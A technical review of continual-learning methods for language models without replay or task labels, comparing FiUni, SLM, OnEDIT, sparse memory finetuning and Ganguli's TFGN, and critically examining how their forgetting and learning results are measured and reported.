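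Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence on long sequences in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*. They trained models on 100 tasks in a row, each with 50 or 100 questions and answers to memorize. They kept no old examples and gave no task identifiers at test time. After the last task, models trained the ordinary way retained an average of 1.2% of the answers across three datasets. With the best single protection from a set that included EWC-style penalties, they retained 8.1%.

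A combination of four methods retained 34.9%. The methods were an importance penalty, a penalty for changing outputs on new data, a new adapter merged into the model after each task, and rehearsal on text that the model itself generated. The generated text and the merged adapters contributed most, and they helped more together than the sum of their separate effects. A strict ban on replay excludes the generated text. Memorizing arbitrary facts is an unusually hard test, because the tasks share little that a model could reuse.

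### When free directions run out

Strict orthogonality limits how many tasks a layer can learn. A layer with $d$ output dimensions has at most $d$ perpendicular directions, so if every task takes $r$ of them, the limit is $d/r$ tasks. For O-LoRA in T5-Large, with $d = 1{,}024$ and $r = 8$, that is 128 tasks. The 15 tasks in the long benchmark use only 120 directions, or 12%, so a shortage of directions cannot explain the low scores on it.

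Useful directions can run out much sooner, however. If a share $c$ of the new gradient's squared length lies in directions that earlier tasks have used, projection removes that share and reduces the first-order progress of each step to

$$\eta\,\lVert g' \rVert^2 = \eta\,(1 - c)\,\lVert g \rVert^2 .$$

For a random gradient after fifteen tasks, $c$ would be about 0.12, too small to slow learning much. But related tasks need similar directions. If 90% of the gradient lies in directions already used, learning slows to a tenth of the normal rate, even though most of the layer's directions are still free. Wang and colleagues found that adapters of rank 2 and rank 16 performed almost equally well in a small T5 model, which suggests that each task depends on only a few directions.

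EWC has no fixed limit, but its penalties accumulate. Suppose the new task and each of $t$ old tasks pull on a weight equally strongly, with the old tasks all pulling it back to the same value. The weight then moves only $1/(1+t)$ as far as the new task alone would move it, or a tenth as far after nine old tasks. Lowering $\lambda$ lets the new task change the weights more but protects the old tasks less. ELLA also has no strict limit, but fewer weights remain free as more of them move.

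The networks that learned late image tasks no better than a linear network had lost plasticity. This is a different problem, because it can occur even when nothing protects the old weights. In a 2024 Nature paper, Shibhansh Dohare and others reported that many units in such networks had stopped responding to any input, the weights had grown large, and the internal representations had become less varied. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a small share of little-used units to new random values. This restores the ability to learn but is not designed to preserve old knowledge.

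A trainer can distinguish the two problems by removing the protection from a copy of the model and training that copy on the new task. If the copy learns as well as a fresh model, the protection was the obstacle. If it still learns poorly, the weights themselves have become hard to train. The small overtrained model that Marek and colleagues studied had run out of spare capacity but kept its plasticity, since it could still learn Spanish, though only by getting worse at English.

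The networks in the 2024 experiments were small and started from random weights, so the results are weak evidence of how soon a pretrained language model would lose plasticity. Fifteen short fine-tuning tasks are also a weak test of plasticity loss. Results from O-LoRA and ELLA may understate the problem because both methods start each task with a newly initialized adapter, much as continual backpropagation resets some units. The risk is probably greater when the same weights are trained through many phases of a billion tokens.

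## Can a model choose where to write new knowledge without task labels?

O-LoRA and ELLA rely on the trainer to decide when to start a new adapter. Without task labels or announced boundaries, an algorithm has to decide this from the data. Some methods look for a change in the data stream and treat it as the start of a new task. Others don't divide the data into tasks, and the most fine-grained of these chooses a few weights to update based on each batch of text.

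### Watching the training loss

Aljundi and colleagues used the simplest signal available, a plateau in the training loss, to decide when to update their importance scores. Their trainer keeps the last five losses and detects a plateau when the mean and the variance both fall below preset thresholds. It then ignores further plateaus until it has seen a peak, which it defines as

$$\mu_{\text{window}} > \mu_{\text{old}} + \sigma_{\text{old}},$$

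where $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses at the last plateau.

In one test, a network learned to recognize actors from six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, shown in order. Without the importance penalty, its accuracy across all episodes rose at first but began to fall after the third. With the penalty, its accuracy kept rising and ended equal to that of a network that had seen the same scenes once in shuffled order. Both versions replayed a small buffer of difficult examples, which was also used to compute the importance scores. Without the buffer, both did clearly worse.

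Aljundi and colleagues do not report how often the rule fired at the wrong time. A false plateau would protect weights before the network had learned the material, and a missed one would leave the newest knowledge unprotected. They average the scores over the whole stream, which limits the harm from any single mistake. A bigger weakness is that the rule detects a change only when the loss rises. It misses new material on which the network already has a low loss, although training on that material can still overwrite earlier knowledge.

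### Comparing each batch with earlier ones

FiUni, the method in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, looks at how a batch would change the model. Elastic weight consolidation uses only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. FiUni uses an approximation that describes each layer by two smaller matrices, one for the inputs that reach the layer and one for the gradients at its output. It extracts the $r$ strongest directions from each, $V$ for the inputs and $U$ for the gradients, and compares two batches by how far these directions overlap:

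$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{2r}\left(\lVert U_i^\top U_j\rVert_F^2 + \lVert V_i^\top V_j\rVert_F^2\right).$$

A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. With 32 examples per task in a small T5 model, related tasks mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.9 and unrelated ones mostly below 0.6. There is no clear gap between the two ranges, so the result depends on where the trainer sets the thresholds. The thresholds for Llama 3.1 8B are as follows:

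| Highest similarity to any stored component | Decision | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | Reuse | Training continues in that component |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Expand | The component gains eight directions |
| Below 0.6 | New | Training starts a new component |

Each component is a weight change of the form $U_k R_k V_k^\top$, in which $U_k$ and $V_k$ stay frozen and only the small matrix $R_k$ is trained. To avoid reacting to noise, FiUni reuses a component or starts a new one only after two consecutive batches agree. It also waits after each expansion or new component. In T5-Large, these waiting periods range from 10 to 200 steps and differ between benchmarks. Choosing them for a particular benchmark gives the detector some information about task length, a weak form of the boundary information it is meant to do without.

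The paper gives no error rate. It plots the decisions along a stream of fifteen datasets, and many look sensible. FiUni started new components when the stream moved from judging whether one sentence follows from another to judging word meanings, and it reused the component for Yelp reviews when Amazon reviews arrived. It also expanded components in the middle of a single dataset. The paper does not count this as a mistake because it defines a task as whatever the model's own statistics group together, and under that definition the detector can hardly be wrong. The paper says it omits backward transfer because the metric requires task boundaries, but the stream consists of known datasets, so their boundaries could have been used for evaluation only.

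Running FiUni once with its own decisions and once with the true boundaries would show how much its errors lower its scores. Without that comparison, the final scores are the best evidence. With Llama 3.1 8B, FiUni averaged 77.9 on the four-task benchmark and 76.0 on the fifteen-task one, slightly ahead of ELLA, which is given the boundaries. With T5-Large, it scored 75.0 and 68.3, about five points below the scores that Das Biswas and colleagues report for ELLA. On TRACE, Llama scored 55.2 with FiUni and between 28 and 35 with every other method in the comparison, including replay. This large a lead probably has some cause besides better detection, such as a difference in prompts or scoring.

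At inference, the model adds all the components together, so a training error cannot send a prompt to the wrong adapter. Errors in choosing a component do their harm during training. If FiUni wrongly starts a new component, it wastes some capacity. If it wrongly reuses one, it trains new material into the matrix that holds the old, and no later step separates them. Even correctly starting a new component does not fully isolate the new task, because that component keeps any directions it shares with earlier ones.

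### Retrieving an adapter for each prompt

Peng, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Language Model with Generalized Continual Learning*, leave the choice until someone uses the model. Their system, SLM, stores several small weight changes for each task. Each has a key, a vector that marks where the task's texts tend to lie. A separate frozen encoder, Sentence-BERT, converts a prompt into a vector of the same kind. The system finds the $K$ nearest keys and adds a weighted average of their weight changes to the model:

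$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} D_i\,\Delta\theta_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} D_i},$$

where $D_i$ is the similarity between the prompt and key $i$. When a new task arrives, the trainer first moves its keys toward its texts, then freezes the keys and trains the weight changes.

On five text-classification datasets, more than half of the retrieved keys came from the right task for 96.1% of inputs. The figure was 86.3% for questions from Yahoo Answers and at least 98% for the other four datasets. These errors had little effect on BERT-base, a small language model, which averaged 79.1% when SLM chose the weight changes and 80.0% when SLM was given the task identifier. The model can still answer correctly after a wrong choice because SLM averages the retrieved weight changes, and some of them usually come from the right task. With T5-Large and only 16 training examples per class, SLM averaged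 73.1%, against 52.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

The Llama-2-7B test used three very different tasks, which the model learned in the order shown.

| Final score | Medical answers | Multiple-choice exam | Financial sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.6 | 13.6 | 87.2 |
| 1% replay | 83.7 | 23.6 | 86.8 |
| SLM | 85.1 | 72.5 | 89.1 |

The exam scores are hard to interpret because guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model with replay may never have learned that task. If it didn't, its low score is weak evidence of forgetting. The task is also nearly obvious from the prompts, since the medical ones include an instruction to answer as a doctor and the financial ones include a request for the sentiment of a tweet. Retrieval would be much harder if the tasks were answering customers' questions for two shops with similar refund policies.

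The formula divides by the total similarity, so even a prompt unlike anything in the training tasks gets a full-strength mixture of weight changes. This did no visible harm on four general reasoning tests, where Llama-2 averaged 65.4% before training, 66.2% with SLM and 51.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. SLM needs no label from the user, but its trainer must know when each task begins in order to create new keys, so it is not task-free.

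### Learning from a stream in one pass

In online continual instruction tuning, the model learns from a stream of prompts and answers and sees each example only once. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *OnEDIT*, study a version with no task identifiers and no known boundaries. Their method makes no attempt to detect tasks. It keeps one adapter that learns from the current batch and a second that slowly accumulates what the first has learned. If $\tau_t$ is the current adapter and $\tau^u_t$ the accumulated one, both measured from their starting point, then

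$$\tau^u_t = a\,\tau^u_{t-1} + b\,(\tau_t - a\,\tau^u_{t-1}), \qquad a = 0.99,\quad b = 0.025.$$

Each step keeps about 96.5% of the accumulated adapter and adds 2.5% of the current one. An earlier batch's direct contribution halves after about 20 batches, or roughly 1,300 examples. OnEDIT then removes 15% of the current adapter's component perpendicular to the accumulated one, which turns the current adapter back toward what the model learned earlier.

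OnEDIT keeps no old examples and stores only the two adapters, whose size does not grow with the stream, so it satisfies a strict ban on replay and is task-free in the strict sense. Lee and colleagues also say that it handles a problem they call imbalance between tasks. Methods that add up one adapter per task give every adapter the same weight, even when several contain much the same information. The term does not refer here to differences in task size.

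| T5-Large, in percentage points | Short benchmark: average score | Short benchmark: backward transfer | Long benchmark: average score | Long benchmark: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, no protection | 48.8 | −26.4 | 17.8 | −58.2 |
| GainLoRA | 66.4 | −20.1 | 29.8 | −39.6 |
| OnEDIT | 67.4 | −16.9 | 38.4 | −30.0 |
| All tasks together | 74.0 | – | 45.3 | – |

GainLoRA, the strongest competitor to OnEDIT, gives each task an adapter and learns how much weight to give each adapter. OnEDIT clearly beats it on the long benchmark but still loses 30 points on earlier tasks. On the short benchmark, Llama 3 8B scored 69.6 with OnEDIT, 67.4 with GainLoRA and 50.4 with an unprotected adapter.

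That last figure is surprisingly low. In FiUni's tests, an unprotected adapter in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 74.9 on the same four tasks, also after a single pass, which is more than OnEDIT achieved. The model versions, training settings and prompts all differ. Lee and colleagues removed the task instructions from the prompts for every method that does not use task identifiers. An instruction to classify the sentiment of a review works much like a task label, so removing it probably explains part of the gap. If so, some results described as task-free depend on labels written into the prompt.

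### Updating a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, choose among far smaller pieces of the model. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, a memory layer replaces one feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. This layer has a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, it compares a query with the keys, takes the 32 best matches in each of four parallel lookups (at most 128 slots in total), and outputs a weighted sum of their values.

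Training every slot that a batch reads still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as syntax. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots by TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words that are frequent in one document but rare elsewhere:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{N+1}{n_i+1}.$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch reads slot $i$, $N$ is the number of background batches, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that read the slot. The trainer updates the values of the highest-ranked slots, 500 per batch for single facts and 10,000 for paragraphs, and freezes everything else. The ranking is recomputed for each batch, so it needs no task labels or boundaries.

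In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with each batch containing paraphrases of a single fact. Lin and colleagues then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. When the methods had learned the new facts about equally well, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning.

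Lin and colleagues also varied the learning rates, LoRA ranks and numbers of trainable slots, and sparse memory fine-tuning gave the best combinations of learning and retention. The methods used different optimizers in the main test, but the sparse method still forgot less when all used the same one. In a second test, on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, it again learned as much as the other methods and forgot less. Both tests concern facts, so they don't show whether a model can learn a skill such as programming this way.

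The ranking depends on its background statistics. Lin and colleagues collected these from 1,000 batches of DCLM, a public collection of web text, as a stand-in for the model's pre-training data. They stored only the counts, so the method uses no replay. When they used the trivia questions as the background instead, forgetting increased substantially, because the counts no longer identified the slots that the model uses for other subjects.

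The counts also stay fixed during training, so a slot that has just been used to store a new fact still appears unused, and a later batch can overwrite it. At 500 slots each, 1,000 facts could already occupy half of the memory if no two shared a slot. A longer stream would show whether new facts begin to overwrite one another.

Most released models have no memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) put them into a half-billion-parameter Qwen model in place of existing blocks. This damaged the model, so they had to repair it by training the new layers on general conversations. In short training runs on factual questions, the repaired model learned more and forgot less with sparse updates than with full fine-tuning. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the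 same team then added memory beside the existing blocks, trained the model on medical exam questions and tested what else had changed.

| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Medical exam | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory in place of blocks, KL ranking | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Memory beside blocks, TF-IDF ranking | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
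| Memory beside blocks, KL ranking | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

The KL ranking compares a slot's share of all reads in the batch with its share in the background. With TF-IDF, the model forgot almost nothing but barely learned. With KL, it learned about half as much as with LoRA. Gupta and colleagues tested only one LoRA setting, so a model trained with a gentler setting that also reached 36.9% might have forgotten little too.

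### A document with both prose and Python

Suppose a model has learned English prose and then Python, and now receives tutorials for a new Python library that are half prose and half code. If the model predicts code more easily than prose, its average loss may fall when the tutorials arrive after a stretch of pure prose. Aljundi and colleagues' rule relies on a rise in loss to detect a change, so it would miss this one.

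FiUni would compare the eight strongest directions of a batch of tutorials with those it has stored. If prose and Python share no directions and the tutorials take four from each, the similarity to each is 4/8, or 0.5. This is below 0.6, so FiUni would start a new component even though both domains are familiar. If prose and Python instead share three directions, and the tutorials have those three, three more from prose and two more from Python, the similarity is 0.75 to prose and about 0.63 to Python. FiUni would then reuse the prose component and train the library's code into it, which could damage the model's prose. SLM would have a different problem because it retrieves once per prompt, so it would apply the same mixture of weight changes to every sentence and every line of code in a tutorial.

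Each token reads its own slots, so a memory layer does not have to classify the document, but training still ranks the slots for the whole batch. The next table gives the TF-IDF scores of three slots for a batch with 100,000 total reads and a background set of 1,000 batches.

| What the slot helps to predict | Reads in this batch | Background batches that read it | Score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
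| English sentence structure | 800 | 980 | 0.16 |
| Python syntax, background mostly prose | 300 | 60 | 8.4 |
| Python syntax, background rich in code | 300 | 900 | 0.32 |
| The new library's name | 40 | 1 | 2.5 |

If the background text is mostly prose, the slot for Python syntax ranks first, and training changes something that all Python code relies on. The slot for the library's name correctly ranks first when the background text contains plenty of code. Someone therefore has to choose background text that covers the abilities worth protecting, even though nobody has to label the document.

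Every batch in Lin and colleagues' experiments comes from a single fact or passage, so the experiments do not test batches that mix unrelated subjects. In a mixed batch, all the subjects share the same 500 slots, and the trainer may leave out slots needed for one of them.

### Can the selector itself forget?

Anything that sorts inputs into tasks is a classifier, so if it keeps learning, it can forget. *SAME* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in models that handle both images and text. In these models, a small trained network called a router sets how much each of several adapters, or experts, contributes to the output. The study trained a model on eight tasks in turn and, after each one, passed the first task's test inputs through the router again. The router's choice of experts for those inputs moved further and further from its original choice.

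They then retrained only the router on the first task's data, leaving the later experts unchanged. Accuracy did not fully recover, so the experts had changed as well. But protecting the experts alone would not be enough. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out that a router can send old inputs to newly added experts even when the old experts are intact.

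Freezing the selector prevents this drift. FiUni computes its statistics on the original pretrained model, and SLM freezes both its text encoder and its finished keys. Lin and colleagues freeze the memory keys and all the layers below the memory, so their model always reads the same slots for a given text. Gupta and colleagues' model has three memory layers, which weakens this guarantee because new values in the first layer change the queries to the next.

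Even a frozen selector can get worse as the number of tasks grows. In SLM, an old prompt may lie closer to a new task's key than to its own, and five tasks are too few to show how often this would happen with a hundred. FiUni compares each batch with every stored component and takes the highest similarity. Adding components can raise that maximum but never lower it, so with fixed thresholds FiUni becomes more likely to reuse an old component as the stream gets longer. Consistent with this, FiUni expanded a component several times when DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia topics, came early in a short stream, but reused components for some of its batches when it came late in a long one. The paper interprets this as useful sharing between related tasks, but a detector that was gradually losing its ability to recognize new material would behave the same way.

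Evaluators can check for both problems by keeping some old prompts for testing only and recording, after each phase, which adapters or slots the model selects for them. They can't run this check on Ganguli's TFGN from the paper alone, which does not disclose how the routing works.

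## What has been shown on a nine-billion-parameter model?

Ganguli's TFGN paper makes the boldest claim so far about continual pre-training without replay or task labels. Ganguli added trainable parts, called an overlay, to two small GPT-2 models from OpenAI and to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, then trained each model on one domain after another, with a billion tokens per phase. The Llama model, which has about nine billion weights with the overlay, started from Meta's released weights and trained on prose, then Python, then mathematics. Its backward transfer was −0.007, meaning that its perplexity on earlier domains rose by an average of 0.7%. Ganguli reports no "visible domain collapse".

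Such a result would matter to anyone adding knowledge to a released model. But the same paper's perplexity tables show that the TFGN models learned much less than ordinary ones, and that less forgetting often came with a worse final model.

### An overlay on three models

Ganguli trained the GPT-2 models on English web text, Python, mathematical web pages, biomedical abstracts, Chinese web text and JavaScript, in that order, but trained Llama on only the first three because of limited compute. Some runs started from pretrained weights and others from random ones.

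In the first phase, which contains only prose, training changes every weight in the model and the overlay. After that, it changes only a fixed set of 101 million of the 739 million weights in GPT-2 Medium with its overlay, and 470 million of Llama's nine billion. This alone should limit forgetting, since most of the model can no longer change. The trainer also has to decide when the first phase ends, so TFGN depends on one task boundary, though apparently on none after that.

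Ganguli describes the mechanism only in outline. The overlay sits inside each of the model's layers. Every token passes through all the weights, but during training the content of the text determines where the changes go, so updates from Python and prose end up in nearly separate parts. Nobody assigns the domains to these parts. The overlay learns to separate text during the prose phase and then applies what it learned to new domains.

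To support the claim that TFGN is the first method of its kind, Ganguli compares it with 13 others on eight yes-or-no criteria, such as using no replay, having at least seven billion parameters and covering at least four domains. Only TFGN meets all eight, but it does so across different runs, because its only models with more than seven billion parameters were trained on just three domains. None of the criteria concerns how well a model learned the new material.

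| Backward transfer | Phases | TFGN | All weights trained | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, random start | 6 | −0.109 | – | – |
| GPT-2 Medium, random start | 6 | −0.083 | −1.170 | −1.005 |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | 6 | −0.135 | −0.541 | −0.393 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random start | 3 | −0.095 | −0.374 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 3 | −0.007 | – | – |

TFGN forgot far less than the baseline in every run that had one, but the pretrained Llama run, which produced the headline figure, had no baseline. *Catastrophic Forgetting Has an Architectural Solution* (2026), Ganguli's essay accompanying the paper, lists that run's backward transfer as about 51 times better than that of ordinary training, but adds in a note that the comparison is with a Llama model that started from random weights. The essay also describes the comparison between the two randomly initialized Llama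 models, which showed a 3.9-fold difference, as strictly matched, although the baseline trained on only half as many tokens per phase.

The replay results in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* cannot be compared directly with TFGN's either, because that paper's phases were a hundred times longer.

Ganguli also tested the models on 500 questions from HellaSwag. Pretrained Llama scored 50.6%, 50.4% and 51.0% after its three phases, a range of three questions. The margin of error on each score is about four points. The results for pretrained GPT-2 Medium are more informative because they include baselines. After the Chinese phase, it scored 39.6% with TFGN, 35.2% with LoRA and 34.4% with full training. At the end of the sequence, the scores were 39.8%, 38.2% and 36.2%. TFGN scored highest both times, though the differences are small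 for 500 questions. Ganguli withheld the scores for the Llama model that started from random weights because of an error in the evaluation code.

### Less forgetting and a worse final model

A model's final perplexity on a domain depends on how well it learned the domain and on how much it then forgot:

$$M_{T,d} = M_{\tau(d),d}\,(1 - \text{bwt}_d).$$

The first factor is the perplexity just after training on the domain, and the second is how much later phases raise it. In pretrained GPT-2 Medium, LoRA forgot about twice as much Python as TFGN, measured by the percentage rise in perplexity, but still ended with the lower perplexity. With LoRA, perplexity was 2.86 after the Python phase and then rose by 38%, to 3.96. With TFGN, it was 4.18 and rose by 18%, to 4.94.

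The same happened in every other domain:

| Final perplexity, pretrained GPT-2 Medium | Prose | Python | Maths | Biomedical | Chinese | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFGN | 27.5 | 4.94 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 3.96 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.90 | 3.96 | 18.64 | 18.15 | 8.42 | 2.63 |
| All weights trained | 28.84 | 3.61 | 18.04 | 18.60 | 5.87 | 2.37 |

In all six domains, LoRA's final perplexity was lower than TFGN's had been immediately after training on that domain. Full training caused the most forgetting, but its final perplexity was worse than TFGN's only on prose. Averaged over the first five domains, forgetting added 0.33 to LoRA's loss and 0.04 to TFGN's, but LoRA's loss had been 0.52 lower before this forgetting.

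TFGN was more consistent than LoRA. The LoRA model got much worse at English and code during the Chinese phase, then partly recovered during the JavaScript phase. If training had stopped after Chinese, TFGN would have been ahead on prose, Python and biomedical text, though LoRA's average loss would still have been lower. A developer who cannot predict which domain comes last might accept a somewhat worse model that fluctuates less.

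A paper can avoid this problem of interpretation by reporting final performance separately. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, gives mean accuracy at the end of an eight-task sequence alongside backward transfer. Ganguli helpfully includes the full perplexity tables, but bases the summary and the comparisons between methods on backward transfer.

The tables also show how much each phase taught the model about its own domain:

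| Fall in perplexity during the domain's own phase | Python | Maths | Biomedical | Chinese | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained, TFGN | 32% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 66% | 28% |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained, LoRA | 57% | 28% | 27% | 66% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained, TFGN | 30% | 0.6% | – | – | – |

In the final phase, training on a billion tokens of mathematics lowered pretrained Llama's perplexity on mathematics by 0.6%, from 17.82 to 17.71. The earlier Python phase had lowered it by 2.4%. This weakens the headline result that Llama forgot little Python in the final phase, because the model also learned almost nothing in that phase.

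The Python phase is better evidence. Llama's perplexity on Python fell substantially, from 16.04 to 11.30, while its perplexity on prose barely changed, from 11.65 to 11.66. The result still needs a comparison with a LoRA adapter trained at a learning rate low enough to stop at the same Python score, since earlier experiments on Llama-2 showed that an adapter trained at a low rate also does little damage.

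Ganguli counts some of TFGN's gains twice. When GPT-2 Medium was trained from random weights, its perplexity on mathematics fell from 49.6 to 41.2 before the mathematics phase began, and only to 41.1 during it. The paper credits the whole 17% drop to mathematics training, and elsewhere credits the same drop to Python. Similarly, perplexity on JavaScript fell from 37.1 to 14.1 before the JavaScript phase and only to 12.1 during it, but Ganguli attributes the full 67% improvement to JavaScript training.

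Improvement on a domain before the model trains on it is called forward transfer. Ganguli presents it as evidence that the overlay keeps updates apart without preventing domains from sharing knowledge. Pretrained Llama's perplexity on JavaScript fell by 27% although it never trained on the language. But ordinary training also produces forward transfer. Training pretrained GPT-2 Medium on Python lowered its JavaScript perplexity from 7.73 to 5.10 with TFGN and from 9.49 to 3.94 with LoRA.

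### Nine billion weights from a random start

The most extreme gap between low forgetting and good performance appears in the Llama models that started from random weights.

| Perplexity | TFGN: prose | TFGN: Python | TFGN: maths | Baseline: prose | Baseline: Python | Baseline: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After prose | 34.9 | 1,753 | 122 | 33.23 | 1,339 | 124 |
| After Python | 35.0 | 808 | 119 | 50.41 | 7.90 | 45.35 |
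| After maths | 35.0 | 1,000 | 89.5 | 36.78 | 12.97 | 19.36 |

After a billion tokens of Python, the TFGN model had a perplexity of 808, meaning it could hardly predict the language. The baseline reached 7.90 with half the data. It then forgot much of what it had gained, in relative terms, but its final Python perplexity was still 77 times lower than TFGN's. TFGN preserved its performance on prose almost perfectly, but its final perplexity there was only 5% lower than the baseline's.

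Judged by backward transfer alone, TFGN would be clearly better here, at −0.095 against −0.374. Ganguli discloses the weak Python result and describes this run as deliberately difficult. A model this size also needs far more than a billion tokens to learn from a random start, but the same was true of the baseline.

An extension of TFGN shows the same tradeoff within a single architecture. Ganguli added a self-regulation layer to a GPT-2 Small model fitted with the overlay. The layer predicts the network's next internal state, makes larger updates when that prediction is wrong, and freezes weights that have settled. Ganguli reports that this version forgets 81% less than an early version of TFGN, and writes that it does so without sacrificing learning.

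| GPT-2 Small with overlay, after three phases | Backward transfer | Prose | Python | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | −0.060 | 36.05 | 13.45 | 46.84 |
| Revised routing | −0.039 | 37.67 | 13.82 | 49.61 |
| With self-regulation, no freezing | −0.019 | 36.87 | 14.83 | 50.24 |
| With self-regulation and freezing | −0.011 | 36.55 | 16.24 | 52.16 |

Every step that reduced forgetting also raised the final perplexity on Python and mathematics. The version with the least forgetting ended with higher perplexity than the early version in all three domains. Python perplexity fell by 41% during the early version's Python phase, but by only 20% during the last version's. A simpler explanation for the 81% is therefore that the self-regulation layer suppresses all kinds of updates, including useful ones.

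### Is the prose-only first phase to blame?

Ganguli attributes the weak learning to the choice of first phase. Most of the weights freeze after training on English prose alone, so the overlay has to handle Python, mathematics and Chinese on top of a model shaped for English. The restriction was deliberate, to test whether the overlay can separate domains that were absent while it formed. The essay calls these conditions close to the most adversarial anyone could construct. Ganguli expects a first phase with a mixture of all the domains to close most of the gap, but has left that experiment for later.

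Ganguli's argument compares TFGN with full training, which can reshape the whole model in each phase, and it plausibly explains some of the gap. But it doesn't explain why the LoRA baseline learned more than TFGN after the same prose phase, even though a rank-256 adapter adds only about 38 million weights to GPT-2 Medium and TFGN trains 101 million.

It also cannot explain the results on prose. After the first phase, pretrained GPT-2 Medium had a perplexity of 26.3 on prose with the overlay and 17.88 without it, although both versions had just trained on a billion tokens of prose. On Chinese, which neither had trained on, the figures were 38.1 and 16.61. On Python and JavaScript, the version with the overlay did slightly better. Before the continual phases began, fitting the overlay seems to have damaged much of what the pretrained model had learned.

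Backward transfer misses this kind of damage because it measures change from the end of each domain's own training phase. It is unclear whether Llama was damaged in the same way, because Ganguli does not report the original model's perplexity or HellaSwag score. For someone who wants to extend a released model, the loss relative to that model matters more than the loss relative to the model after training on another billion tokens of prose.

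A mixed first phase might well produce a better model, but it would change what the experiment tests. The model would learn all six domains together at the start, and the later phases would train it further on domains it had already learned. This could still be useful to a developer who knows the future domains in advance, but it would provide little evidence about how the model learns new ones.

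### Domain collapse as a measure

Ganguli's samples of generated text address a real weakness of perplexity. Suppose a model has a 1% chance at every token of switching from English to Python, and continues in Python once it has switched. On held-out prose, this takes 1% off the probability of each correct token, so perplexity rises by only about 1%. The perplexity test always supplies the correct preceding text, however, while a model that generates text builds on its own output. The probability that it will have switched within 50 tokens is

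$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39,$$

and within 200 tokens it is about 0.87. A change that barely affects perplexity could therefore ruin most long answers.

Ganguli used 18 prompts, three from each domain, and labeled each answer by domain by hand. The paper prints answers to one English prompt, the start of a sentence about the history of artificial intelligence. After the Python phase, the fully trained GPT-2 Medium drifted into describing a function's arguments and then wrote code. The LoRA version produced a software license, and the Llama baseline wrote code comments and import statements. After the Chinese phase, both GPT-2 baselines switched to Chinese partway through the sentence. All five TFGN models continued in English after the Python phase, and the three GPT-2 TFGN models also did so after the Chinese phase.

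The contrast is clear, but every baseline in these samples started from random weights and had been trained on at most a billion tokens of prose. Ganguli reports that the pretrained GPT-2 baselines also collapsed, but does not print their answers, and did not train an ordinary pretrained Llama for comparison. The TFGN model with a Python perplexity of 808 had not learned Python, so staying in English was no achievement for it.

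The labels record an answer's domain, not whether it makes sense. Ganguli labels the three TFGN models' answers to a Chinese prompt as coherent, and *Catastrophic Forgetting Has an Architectural Solution* also describes them as coherent. Two of the three are strings of Chinese characters that form no sentences, and the third mixes similar strings with Japanese characters. The baselines wrote mostly readable Chinese, which fits their much lower perplexity on Chinese, but it had little to do with the prompt.

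The perplexity results contradict the essay's further conclusion that the collapsed baselines can no longer model prose at all. The Llama baseline's perplexity on prose rose from 33 to 50 after training on Python, then fell to 37 after training on mathematics, whose web pages contain plenty of English. The model probably kept much of its English after the Python training but became less likely to use it, as in the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found.

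A larger test would make domain collapse a useful measure. If a model stays in English on all three prose prompts, its true rate of collapse could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. With 300 prompts and no failures, that upper limit would fall to 1%. Simple software can tell code from prose and Chinese from English, so a test of that size would take little effort. It should also check that the answers make sense in the new domain.

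### Nearly perpendicular gradients

The evidence for the mechanism comes from the angles between gradients. For each pair of domains, Ganguli computed the absolute cosine between their gradients on the weights that TFGN trains after the first phase. The averages ranged from 0.02 to 0.09, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. No penalty or projection forces the gradients to be perpendicular during training.

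The paper's summary gives a more impressive figure, an orthogonality of at least 99.59%. This comes from the formula

$$\sqrt{1 - \cos^2},$$

which stays close to 1 even when gradients overlap noticeably. A cosine of 0.3 would still give 95%. In pretrained GPT-2 Medium, which has the 99.59% score, only 41% of the cosines were below Ganguli's own threshold of 0.1. In pretrained Llama, the cosine between Python and JavaScript was 0.705. Ganguli interprets this as correct recognition of two related languages.

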